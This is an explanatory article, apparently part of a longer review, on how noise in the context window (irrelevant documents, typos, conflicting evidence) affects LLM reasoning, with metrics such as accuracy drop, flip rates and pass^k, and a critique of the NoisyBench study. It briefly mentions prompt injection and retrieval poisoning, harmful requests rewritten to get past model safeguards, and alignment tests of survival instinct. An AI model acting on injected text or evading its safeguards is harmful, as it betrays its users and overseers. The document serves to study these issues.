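# How noise in the context window affects the reasoning of large language models

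## What a context window holds and what counts as noise in it

A large language model writes by predicting the next small piece of text from all the text before it. Its context window is everything it can read when it does this: instructions, documents, earlier conversation and its own working. Noise is either material in the window that doesn't help with the task or a defect in the task's wording, and neither should change the right answer. Developers mostly test models on short, tidy problems, but models in use read misspelt requests, irrelevant search results, old messages and faulty output from other programs. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added irrelevant material to eleven standard tests, and the average score fell for all seven of the 2025 reasoning models it tested.

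Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Intrusion Pathway* that a current model rarely receives a question by itself. The question comes with retrieved passages, tool results and snippets of conversation. Suppose a shop uses a language model to answer customers, and on 20 April a customer types, "Can I still retrun the kettle I bought in March? It leaks." The shop's software puts other text around the message before it reaches the model.

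| Part of the context window | Content | Bearing on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shop's instructions | Be polite; today is 20 April | The date matters, the manners do not |
| Customer's message | The question, with "return" misspelt | The question matters, the slip does not |
| Retrieved document | Current policy: customers may return faulty goods within 60 days | Needed |
| Retrieved document | A superseded policy with a limit of 30 days | Supports a different answer |
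| Retrieved document | How to return a gift card | None |
| Earlier conversation | The customer's new delivery address | None, for this question |
| Tool result | Order record: kettle, 3 March, then forty lines of warehouse codes | The date of purchase matters, the codes do not |

The answer is yes, because 48 days have passed and the current policy allows 60. It depends on a few dozen words in a context that could easily contain several thousand.

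### How the text gets there and what the model does with it

Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 1.33 tokens per English word and lists a window of 200,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.05 million for GPT 5.6 Sol. *The Great Gatsby* is about 64,000 tokens and *War and Peace* about 753,000, so the larger window can hold all of *War and Peace*. The paper uses "context" for the text and "context window" for the space that holds it, though in everyday usage the two terms are often interchangeable.

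Earlier tokens influence the next one through attention. A model contains many attention heads, small components that work in parallel. To help predict the next token, each head assigns a weight to every earlier token, combines information from those tokens in proportion to their weights, and passes the result to the rest of the computation. Each head's weights add up to one, so any weight on the gift-card page leaves less for the returns policy. A standard model has no separate step that discards useless text beforehand, so any selection has to happen through these weights and the computation around them.

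Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For the kettle, the chain might be "It was bought on 3 March and today is 20 April, which is 48 days. The limit is 60, so yes." Each step joins the context window as soon as the model writes it, and later steps build on it. A reasoning model is one trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers.

Retrieval fetches documents from outside the model and places them in the window. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement as a retriever, which picks the documents, and a generator, the language model that composes an answer from them. A dense retriever turns the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers, scores how similar each passage's list is to the question's, and returns the passages with the highest scores. Older methods such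 as BM25 score shared words instead. Both measure how much a passage resembles the question, not whether it answers it. They can therefore return what *NOVA* (2026) describes as passages that share a topic or keywords with the question but lack the details needed to answer it, and the gift-card page was retrieved this way.

An agent is a model that works in repeated steps, calling tools and reading their output. In the simple loop that Belcak and colleagues use, the model issues one command at a time, and the software appends the command and its result to the conversation. Unless someone prunes the conversation, the context window at step 40 still holds everything from the first 39 steps.

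Developers can also train a finished model further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, a scoring rule grades the model's own attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Lee and colleagues tried both as remedies for noise.

### Noise by its relation to the answer

Early work on retrieval often divided unhelpful passages into relevant and irrelevant ones. *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training* (2024) added a category for passages that are on topic but false. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, explain why a single "irrelevant" class is too coarse. For example, the incomplete sentence "Greece is located on the continent of" could follow a statement that Messi is a football player, that Japan is in Asia, that Greece is in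 Asia, or that colourless green ideas sleep furiously. None of these statements contains the information needed for the right answer, so all four count as irrelevant on the usual definition, but one would expect them to affect a reader or a model differently.

Recent work therefore uses five classes. Kukreja and colleagues illustrate them with sentences placed before "The capital of Germany is".

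| Class | Sentence | Relation to the answer, Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| Golden | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | Contains it |
| Counterfactual | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | Asserts a rival answer |
| Related | "The capital of France is Paris." | Gives the same kind of fact about something else |
| Irrelevant | "Computers are useful." | A coherent statement from an unrelated field |
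| Random | "Calculator." | An arbitrary word or string that states nothing |

Researchers do not use these names consistently. The "random" documents of Cuconasu and colleagues are ordinary Wikipedia passages picked by chance, most of which would fall under "irrelevant" in the table. Their "distracting" documents are closer to "related", such as a passage about the colour of Joséphine's horse when the question is about the colour of Napoleon's. "Counterfactual" is the easiest label to misread. Kukreja and colleagues use it for a false answer to the question being asked. Niu and colleagues use it for a false statement about something else, such as "Japan is in Africa" ahead of the question about Greece, which does not suggest a wrong answer to that question.

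A distractor is a piece of irrelevant content that an experimenter adds to a problem or its context. A hard negative is a distractor written to resemble the question but containing nothing that helps answer it. Lee and colleagues produced theirs by giving a language model each test question and asking it to write one.

The five classes come from tasks that involve recalling single facts, so they have to be broadened somewhat to fit reasoning. Golden context was defined above as context that contains the answer, but no document in the kettle case contains the word "yes". The answer follows only from combining the limit in the policy with the date in the order record. For a problem with several steps, golden context has to include every premise the conclusion needs, even one that looks unrelated to the question by itself. A filter based on resemblance to the question is most likely to discard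 useful context when a premise looks unrelated in this way.

### Noise by form and by origin

Noise can be added content or a defect in wording that someone would have had to write anyway. *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes seven types across these two forms. Added content includes documents that are off-topic, on-topic but without the answer, or false. Defects include spelling mistakes, stretched-out words, and links or pieces of code in the middle of prose. Strings of words that form no sentence are hard to assign to either form, because on a real web page they are damaged text, but Wu and colleagues made theirs by combining words at random.

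Their remaining type is a question with a false premise, such as one about who ran Google when it was restructured into Alphabet in 2017 (the restructuring took place in 2015). This defect of wording does not fit the definition of noise because it changes the right answer. Wu and colleagues counted a model as correct when it replied that the question was factually incorrect. Likewise, the typo "retrun" is noise, but a typo that turned 60 days into 40 in the only copy of the policy would not be, because it would change the answer that the documents support.

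Sorting by origin tells a developer where the trouble enters. In the kettle case the misspelling came from the user, the gift-card page from retrieval, the delivery address from conversation history and the warehouse codes from a tool. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, went through large logs of people using agents and looked for kinds of noise that were both frequent and costly. On the user's side they found:

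- ambiguous instructions
- instructions that contradict earlier ones
- redundant information
- drift from one topic to another
- questions that deliberately probe the limits of what the agent knows

Tools contributed failed calls, incomplete responses, wrong outputs, misleading signals and, again, redundant information. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) also separates user noise from tool noise, and adds outdated tool output and requests that change during the exchange.

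Some items on these lists are not strictly noise. If the customer had bought two kettles in March, on different dates, the right response might be to ask which one leaks. Wang and colleagues address this by requiring that the task remain solvable however they alter a request or a tool result. Without some such condition, a failure could mean that the model was fragile or merely that it lacked information it needed.

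### Where the definition is hard to apply

Conflicting evidence matters most. The superseded policy in the kettle example looks like clutter, but it gives a reason to answer no. A careful reader would reach the same conclusion on the same grounds without the gift-card page, but whoever removes the old policy has already decided which policy applies. The model should therefore ignore noise but weigh conflicting evidence.

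*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) shows that the right way to handle conflicting documents can vary within a single question. In one example, a model is asked what year Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963, for the basketball player, another gives 1956, for a professor of the same name, and a third gives 1998, which is a planted error. A good answer reports 1963 and 1956, each with the right man, and rejects 1998. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six types of conflict. When the conflict comes from misinformation, faulty inference or change over time, the model should choose one answer. When it comes from ambiguous names, differences of perspective or differences in level of detail, the model should give a balanced account of all the evidence.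 The two returns policies conflict because of change over time, so the model can use their dates to choose between them.

Papers differ on whether false information counts as noise. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) usefully separates conflicts among pieces of context from conflicts between the context and what the model learned in training. It lists noise as one cause of the first kind, alongside outdated documents and crafted misinformation. Wu and colleagues count false documents as a type of noise. The narrower usage, which excludes false documents, seems preferable because a model that answers "Munich" after reading that Munich is the capital of Germany may be following an instruction to rely on its documents. Losing track of the correct answer, Berlin, after reading an irrelevant remark about computers is a different failure, and a combined score for "noise" would not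 distinguish the two.

Material can also help without containing the answer. Niu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, the words "In Argentina, people speak the language of", and its top continuations included "love" and "football". When they added a sentence saying that the primary language in Russia is Russian, the top continuations turned to Spanish. The added sentence contains nothing about Argentina, but it was not noise for that question because it shows that the answer should be the name of a language.

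Defining noise by its effect on accuracy would avoid such puzzles, but that effect is a poor basis for a definition because it depends on the test set-up. Cuconasu and colleagues reported that adding random documents improved accuracy by up to 35%, in tests on small models from 2023 that had to answer in at most five tokens. In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gain under the original conditions with Llama 2 and MPT. They then tested newer models, using their expected prompt format and raising the cut-off on answers from 15 tokens to 100. The gain shrank considerably for Llama 3 and vanished for several other models, and cut-off or malformed answers accounted for a substantial share of the errors. It is better to classify a passage by what it contributes to the answer and then check for unintended help, as Lee and colleagues did with a filtering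 step that removed 2.7% of their examples.

Whether a piece of text is noise depends on the question, so the same text can stop being noise one turn later. The delivery address has no bearing on whether the customer may return the kettle, but it becomes essential if the next message is "Then please send me a new one." Belcak and colleagues define long tasks as those in which later actions depend on earlier observations, but they also note that a model need not consider the whole history at every step. Deleting text is therefore riskier than ignoring it, because a later step may need it.

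### Accidental noise and text meant to mislead

Everything in the kettle example got there by accident. Other text enters a window because someone wants the model to go wrong: fabricated articles, documents planted in a collection so that a retriever will find them (a poisoning attack), or instructions to the model hidden in a web page (prompt injection). A false sentence can be an honest mistake or a plant, and its content alone may not reveal which. Attackers can also respond to defences by looking for whatever still works, whereas spelling mistakes do not change when a developer learns to handle them. Good results on accidental noise are therefore weak evidence about attacks, and Kukreja and colleagues state that their experiments do not establish how adversarial inputs affect models.

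Some experiments fall between the two. The kinds of noise in *AgentNoiseBench* come from ordinary use, and nobody in the simulated exchange means any harm, but Wang and colleagues had a language model write the actual instances instead of sampling them from their logs. They repeatedly revised the model's instructions so that the noise would harm the performance of a strong reference agent, such as OpenAI's o3, as much as possible while keeping each task solvable. Scores under such noise are better evidence of how a model copes with difficult cases than of how often it would fail on an average day.

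## Robustness, logical consistency and reliability, and how each is measured

Robustness is how little a model's performance changes when noise is added to a task. Logical consistency means drawing the conclusion that the relevant premises support, and drawing the same one whenever those premises are the same. Reliability is dependable performance in use, which includes robustness to noise. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another, so each needs its own measures.

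### Robustness as a drop in accuracy

The simplest measures compare clean accuracy, the share of problems a model solves without noise, with noisy accuracy, the share of the same problems it solves with noise. The absolute drop is clean accuracy minus noisy accuracy, and the relative drop is that difference divided by clean accuracy. A model that falls from 90% to 80% and one that falls from 40% to 30% both lose 10 points, but their relative drops are 11% and 25%. Papers do not always specify which drop they report. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "accuracy drop" for either, so a drop of 20% from a clean score of 80% could leave a model at 60% or 64%.

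A model whose accuracy drops only slightly can be robust and still perform poorly throughout, as *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) points out. If a model solves only 4% of problems, its accuracy can fall by at most four percentage points. The same paper proposes Cohen's h, a standard statistic for comparing two proportions, which gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%. With Cohen's h, a fall from 98% to 96%, which doubles the number of errors, counts for about three times as much as a fall from 52% to 50%.

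Both kinds of drop are usually averaged over all the noise the experimenter added. Worst-case accuracy is stricter, because a problem counts as solved only if the model solves every noisy version of it. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) called this measure "macro accuracy" in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. They took 100 school arithmetic problems and made many versions of each, adding one irrelevant sentence per version. Of the problems that the models (Codex and GPT-3.5, both from 2022) had originally solved with basic prompts, no more than 18% were solved consistently across all types of added sentence.

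Worst-case scores depend heavily on how many versions of each problem are tested. If a model has an independent 1% chance of failing each version, it has about a 90% chance of solving all of them when there are ten, and less than a 1% chance when there are 500. Two worst-case scores are therefore comparable only if the tests used similar numbers and kinds of versions.

### Changes that cancel out

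Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 problems clean and 88 with noise. The absolute drop is 2 points and the relative drop is 2.2%, which looks like robustness. The individual answers might still have moved a good deal:

| | Right with noise | Wrong with noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when clean | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Wrong when clean | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

Eighteen results changed, ten from right to wrong and eight from wrong to right, so most of the changes cancelled out in the total. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which deals with replacing an old model with a new one, calls the first kind of change a negative flip and the second a positive flip. The negative flip rate here is 10%. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) uses "churn" for the extent of the change, as opposed to the net difference. McNemar's test, the usual statistical check for paired results, compares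 the 10 with the 8 and leaves out the 82 problems whose results didn't change. It would correctly show no good evidence of a net loss, but a user with one of the ten questions would still be worse off.

Some papers report a flip rate that counts any change of answer, including a change from one wrong answer to another, so the rate alone is a poor guide to accuracy. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 Nano both changed about 19.5% of their answers under the same kind of rewording, but Qwen lost 6 points of accuracy and GPT-4.1 Nano lost 8. More of Qwen's changes were from one wrong answer to another.

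Flips also happen without any noise, because most models generate text partly at random and may answer the same question differently each time. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) separated the effect of noise from this randomness. They placed ten different blocks of made-up words, each 10,000 tokens long, in front of benchmark questions. For each question, they sampled 20 answers without a block and 20 with one, two for each block, and compared the success rates. Their "instability" is the average size of the change in success rate per question, whether up or down. Their "worst-tail degradation" is the average drop in success rate among the tenth of questions that suffered most.

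Both measures would be above zero even if the blocks had no effect, because 20 samples give only a rough success rate and the worst tenth will include some questions by chance. Zhang and colleagues estimated this bias by resampling the clean answers as though some had come from the noisy condition, then subtracted it. The table gives the corrected results for four models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting.

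| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Net change (points) | Instability (points) | Loss in worst tenth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.8 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.2 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

GPT-5.4 would appear robust if judged by net change alone. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points from meaningless text but lost 21.5 points on the questions it handled worst. If anything, the instability measure understates sensitivity to a particular block of noise, because it averages over the ten blocks before taking the size of the change. A question that one block helped and another hurt can therefore count as stable.

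### Logical consistency and the extra premise

In deductive logic, premises entail a conclusion when no possible situation makes all the premises true and the conclusion false. Adding a premise can only rule out situations, so it cannot create a counterexample, and anything that followed before still follows. Logicians call this property monotonicity. It firmly supports the idea that noise should not matter, because if the facts in a problem entail its answer, no additional sentence can undo the entailment.

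If a buyer picks up two pens at £2 each, the bill comes to £4. If the problem also mentions that her brother owns three pens, the answer is still £4, and a model that answers £10 has wrongly included his pens in the bill. If the extra sentence is instead "The till is faulty", some careful readers would still answer £4, while others would say that the bill could be any amount.

The faulty till illustrates an objection to using monotonicity as the standard. Readers assumed that the shop would charge the marked price, with no discount or mistake, although this was not stated in the original problem. Nearly every everyday problem requires similar assumptions, and new information can justify withdrawing a conclusion that depends on them. Logicians call this kind of inference non-monotonic. Readers also expect people to have a reason for mentioning a fact. On this view, a model that looks for a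 use for the brother's pens is applying a sensible reading habit, and the test is at fault for breaking the normal conventions of conversation.

The objection helps explain the error but does little to justify it, since no ordinary reading puts the brother's pens on the buyer's bill. It does mean that in a fair test, the extra sentence must leave the answer unchanged under the assumptions ordinary readers bring to the problem, which is a stronger condition than leaving a formal deduction intact. Shi and colleagues checked by hand that their added sentences did not affect the solution. Another remedy is to write the assumptions into the problem ("the bill is the total of the marked prices"), so that the premises entail £4 and a remark about the till cannot change that.

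Monotonicity does not help when evidence conflicts, as with the two returns policies in the kettle example. If both are treated as premises of equal standing, they contradict each other, and in classical logic any conclusion follows from a contradiction. Avoiding this requires a judgement about which policy to keep.

*Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova, 2024) tested whether seven open models, including Llama 2 and Mixtral, would keep agreeing with a generalisation after new information was added. The researchers took everyday generalisations that a model had accepted, such as "Birds fly", left the question and the model's "yes" in the conversation, and asked again after inserting a new sentence. When the new sentence was unrelated, agreement fell below 50% for four of the seven models. Agreement also fell significantly after a supporting example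 such as "Owls fly". Repeating a question can itself suggest that the first answer was wrong, so the new sentence may not account for the whole fall. After an exception such as "Penguins don't fly", agreement fell for every model. This result is harder to interpret, because the paper describes it as human-like but also notes that people still accept "Birds fly" when they hear about penguins.

### Consistent answers and correct ones

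Other tests of logical consistency compare a model's answers to related questions. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of Macaw, an older question-answering model, which answered yes to "Is a sparrow a bird?" and "Does a bird have feet?" but no to "Does a sparrow have feet?" *Aligning with Logic* (2024) measures how often a model reverses its judgement when the question is negated. For example, a model that judges A better than B should deny that A is worse than B. A model could get the maximum score of 1 even if all its judgements were wrong, as long as it reversed each one when the question was negated.

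A model can also be robust to noise and still be wrong. If it puts the two pens at £5 both with and without the mention of the brother, its answer is stable but incorrect. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), a study of how models react when the options in a multiple-choice question are reordered, found that more accurate models changed their answers less, with a rank correlation of −0.95. But counting changed answers misses the questions to which a model always gives the same wrong answer.

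A right answer can also come from invalid steps. If someone buys two pens at £2 each, a model that adds the number of pens to the price gets 2 + 2 = 4, the correct bill. With three pens, the same method gives £5 instead of £6. Comparing final answers is convenient but cannot reveal an invalid method when the answers agree, so some tests also score the written steps. Here, a model is logically consistent under noise only if the relevant premises support its conclusion both with and without the noise.

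### Success on every attempt

Reliability concerns how a system performs over repeated use. Programmers who test code-writing models often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. This measure suits tasks where an automatic check can pick out a successful attempt. But when several customers ask for the same kind of refund, each gets only one attempt, so every attempt needs to succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), which tests agents with simulated airline and shop customers, therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The two measures are the same when k is 1.

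As k increases above 1, pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds) and pass^k (the chance that all k succeed) diverge quickly. They can therefore separate two systems that have the same average success rate of 90%. Suppose the first system always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Its pass@8 and pass^8 are both 0.90. If the second has a 0.9 chance of success on each attempt at any task, its pass@8 is almost 1 and its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 0.43. The first system is easier to work with if its owner can find out which tasks it fails and send them elsewhere.

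To estimate pass^k and pass@k, testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. For pass^k, they divide the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successes by the number of ways to choose k from all n attempts. For pass@k, they do the same with the failures and subtract the result from 1. If an agent succeeds on four of five attempts, six of the ten possible pairs of attempts contain only successes, so pass^2 is 0.6. No pair contains only failures, so pass@2 is 1.

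Real systems fall between two extremes, one where a system always passes some tasks and always fails the rest, and one where it has the same chance of passing every task. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites a success rate of 61% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on single attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks, and 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. If its chance had been 61% on every task, the second figure would have been about 2%, so it must have handled some tasks dependably and others hardly at all. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter agent scored 81.6% on single attempts at the retail tasks in a later version of the benchmark, and 56.1% when it had to succeed on all four attempts. An equal chance on every task would have given 44%.

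Some newer agents fail more consistently. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each multi-stage analytical task. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, which means it either passed or failed each task on all three attempts. On another group, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the failures recurred across attempts, so retrying would have helped those agents little.

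Worst-case accuracy requires a model to solve every version of a problem, just as pass^k requires it to succeed on all k attempts at the same task. In practice the two measures overlap. The simulated customers in *τ-bench* can word the same request differently on each attempt, so its pass^k reflects both the model's randomness and its sensitivity to wording.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Engineers define reliability as the chance that a system will work without failing for a set time under stated conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that this definition does not yet transfer to AI agents. Nobody has settled whether an agent has failed if it reaches the right result by an unsafe route, the range of tasks is open-ended, and the conditions of use keep changing. As a working substitute, they propose twelve metrics under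 four headings, drawn from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries.

| Dimension | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost a similar amount |
| Robustness | Accuracy when tools fail, when data and tool interfaces change format, and when instructions are reworded, each divided by normal accuracy |
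| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate (calibration), whether it is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination), and a combined score for both |
| Safety | How often the agent keeps to its constraints, and how serious the breaches are |

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety stays outside it, because an average would hide rare but catastrophic failures.

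Outcome consistency is the metric closest to pass^k. If an agent succeeds on a task with frequency p, the task's score is (2p − 1)², which is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Over many runs, the uneven system above would score 1 and the erratic one 0.64. The three robustness metrics are ratios of noisy to clean accuracy, so they are another form of the relative drop and also fail to show changes that cancel out. They are capped at 1, so they do not show improvement under noise either.

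Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, the newest being GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The other 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks were excluded because other researchers had found errors in them. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. Accuracy rose steadily across the period, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

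Calibration improved noticeably, and the most recent models broke fewer rules. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where models got better at estimating their overall success rate but not at predicting which tasks they would fail. Outcome consistency remained low, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Most models handled tool failures and format changes well. Rewording the instructions caused more problems, particularly on GAIA, even though it seems like a milder change.

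Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model capable enough never to fail would be perfectly consistent, but reply that current agents are far from that point. Their consistency metric also gives a high score to a model that fails every time. When a model goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its score on that task falls from 1 to 0, although most users would call that progress. Some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that low accuracy was the likely reason. Two of the three robustness metrics were also already close to their maximum, so they had little room to rise. The slow growth of the overall score is therefore weaker evidence of stagnation than it first appears. The finding that agents often fail tasks they have shown they can solve does not depend on how the overall score is calculated.

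The robustness figures cover only some kinds of noise in the context window. They test defects of wording, since the reworded instructions included typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments. But the main results used the "medium" setting, and irrelevant passages and cluttered tool output belonged to the "severe" one. An agent could therefore score close to 1 for robustness on these tests without encountering a distractor like those Shi and colleagues added to their arithmetic problems.

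## Whether scores on clean benchmarks predict behaviour on noisy input

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers, and developers often choose a model by its benchmark scores. A short argument suggests that these scores are a poor guide to how a model will perform in use:

1. Benchmarks mostly present clean input.
2. The input that models read in use is noisy.
3. Noise lowers accuracy.
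4. The loss varies from model to model and from task to task.
5. A clean score therefore does not determine a model's accuracy in use.

If noise reduced every model's score by a quarter on every task, noisy accuracy would simply be clean accuracy multiplied by 0.75. When losses vary, clean scores might still predict how models rank on noisy input without predicting how accurate each one will be. Suppose three models score 90%, 80% and 50% without noise and lose 30, 25 and 10 points with it. They end up at 60%, 55% and 40%, in the same order as before, but no one could have predicted from the clean scores that the best model would fail 40% of the time. The ranking is enough for a developer who has already decided to use a model and only has to pick one, but a developer deciding whether any model is good enough needs to know the noisy accuracy itself.

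### Clean tests and noisy use

Most benchmarks have clean input, but not all. Some retrieval datasets include hard negatives, and the simulated customers in τ-bench word their requests in varying ways. Medical exams are a clearer case of clean input. A doctor meeting a patient for the first time has to ask about symptoms and order tests, while avoiding pointless ones. *Beyond MedQA* (2025) points out that an exam question often supplies the same information directly and precisely. This makes the exam easier because the question contains little clutter and also because someone has already gathered the facts, though the second reason is unrelated to noise.

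The second premise is hard to dispute as a general statement, but it leaves out how often noise occurs. The experiments below add noise or some other defect to every problem in their altered conditions, so they measure what it does when it is present. Accuracy in use also depends on the share of requests that contain it. If that share is q, then

accuracy in use = (1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × noisy accuracy.

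A model that solves 84% of problems with clean input and 33% with hard negatives would solve about 79% overall if one request in ten contained a hard negative, and 58.5% if half of them did. A developer who knew both scores exactly would still need to look at real requests to estimate q, the share that contain a hard negative.

### The design of NoisyBench

NoisyBench, a set of tests that Lee and colleagues published in January 2026, provides broad evidence on the third and fourth premises for 2025 reasoning models. It covers eleven datasets of four kinds.

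| Kind of task | Datasets | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | SealQA, MultihopRAG, MuSiQue | Picking out the right information from outside sources |
| Reasoning | BBEH-Mini, AIME25, GPQA-Diamond | Logic, competition mathematics, science |
| Alignment | Self-Awareness, Survival-Instinct, BBQ | Signs of potentially harmful behaviour, and social bias |
| Tool use | τ-bench retail and airline | Serving simulated customers with the help of tools |

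Each of the 2,766 problems appears in four conditions. One is clean, and the others add randomly chosen documents, random conversations from WildChat (a collection of real exchanges with chatbots), or a hard negative. For the retrieval tasks, Lee and colleagues used the hard negatives already in the datasets. For most of the other datasets, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write long ones.

They then used a language model to filter these distractors, first discarding any that altered the question, then any that contained or implied the right answer. They also searched the random documents and conversations for leaked questions and relevant information, and found none.

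The filter may have been less strict than it sounds. In its published prompts, the distractor is an "incorrect option" that must be of the same type as the answer, so if the answer is a date, the distractor must be a date too. That wording suits a wrong choice in a multiple-choice question better than a document of several pages. Some of the distractors that passed could therefore have changed what a careful reader would answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the seven models tested, and it is unclear whether its own distractors were easier or harder for it to handle.

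The noisy conditions also contained much more text. In every dataset except AIME25, most distractors were over 12,000 tokens long, so part of the loss may come from length alone. Lee and colleagues partly addressed this by mixing kinds of distractor while holding the total length constant. The mixtures lowered scores more than any single kind, which suggests that content matters as well as length. In practice, a context window can easily contain several kinds of distractor at once.

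### What happened to the scores

The table below gives each model's average over the eleven datasets. Lee and colleagues used a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to low scores. The last column, which is not in their paper, gives the ordinary mean calculated from their published scores.

| Model | Clean | Random documents | Random chat | Hard negatives | Fall with hard negatives | Same fall, ordinary mean |
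|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 | 38% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 | 34% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 | 30% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 | 35% | 26% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 | 40% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 | 44% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 | 81% | 45% |

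Across seven models, eleven datasets and three noisy conditions, the noisy score was lower than the matching clean score in 227 of 231 comparisons. In the other four, DeepSeek-R1 scored 100% on an alignment test both with and without noise.

Some other results are exceptions. As noted above, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was more accurate with Zhang and colleagues' made-up words. Lee and colleagues sent models harmful requests rewritten to get past the models' safeguards. Adding random documents raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's average refusal rate for these requests from 38.1% to 49.0%, without making it refuse more harmless questions. The third premise is therefore a strong tendency with some exceptions.

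For most of the datasets, Lee and colleagues report pass@k (at least one success in k attempts), with k set to 8 where the original benchmark gave no value. For the tool tasks, they report pass^k (success on every attempt). Neither score is the chance that a user gets a right answer. The average combines the lenient measure with the strict one, so it is more useful for comparing conditions than for estimating how often a model would be right in use.

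### Checking the largest claims against the table

The paper's abstract reports a drop of up to 80% in state-of-the-art models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the second smallest of the seven models and by far the weakest on clean input, fell by 80.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the introduction mentions alongside the 80% figure, fell by 38.3%.

Much of the 80.6% fall comes from the use of a harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. For scores of 50, 50 and 1, the ordinary mean is about 34 and the harmonic mean about 3, because the reciprocal of 1 is fifty times that of 50. With hard negatives, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on the retail tasks fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The reciprocal of 0.8 is 1.25, which is 72% of the sum for all eleven scores (1.74). On an ordinary mean, the model falls from 48.5 to 26.8, or by about 45%. With random documents,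 it falls by about 25% on an ordinary mean, compared with the reported 64%.

A harmonic mean is a poor basis for a headline claim about how much noise reduces accuracy. It is defensible if a system has to be good at everything, since it prevents high scores on easy tasks from making up for failure on a hard one.

The text also wrongly attributes two drops on BBQ, the test of social bias, to random distractors. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 94.0% to 60.5% and DeepSeek-R1 from 93.0% to 33.7%, but the table lists both low scores under the hard-negative condition. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.0% with random documents and 84.0% with random conversations, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 87.0% and 85.0%.

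Another dataset, Survival-Instinct, gives better support for the broader claim that random text can affect alignment tests. Random conversations lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84.4% to 53.7%. The ICLR 2026 version of the paper by Lee and colleagues has a slightly different title, but its abstract still gives the figure of 80%.

Some of the losses may not be failures of reasoning. GPQA-Diamond questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, but the 8-billion-parameter model scored 17.4% when given random documents. This suggests that the model often gave no usable answer, perhaps because it ran out of tokens or lost track of the question, although the published scores cannot confirm this. The user would still be left without an answer, but the remedy would differ from the one for faulty reasoning.

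### How well the clean ranking survived

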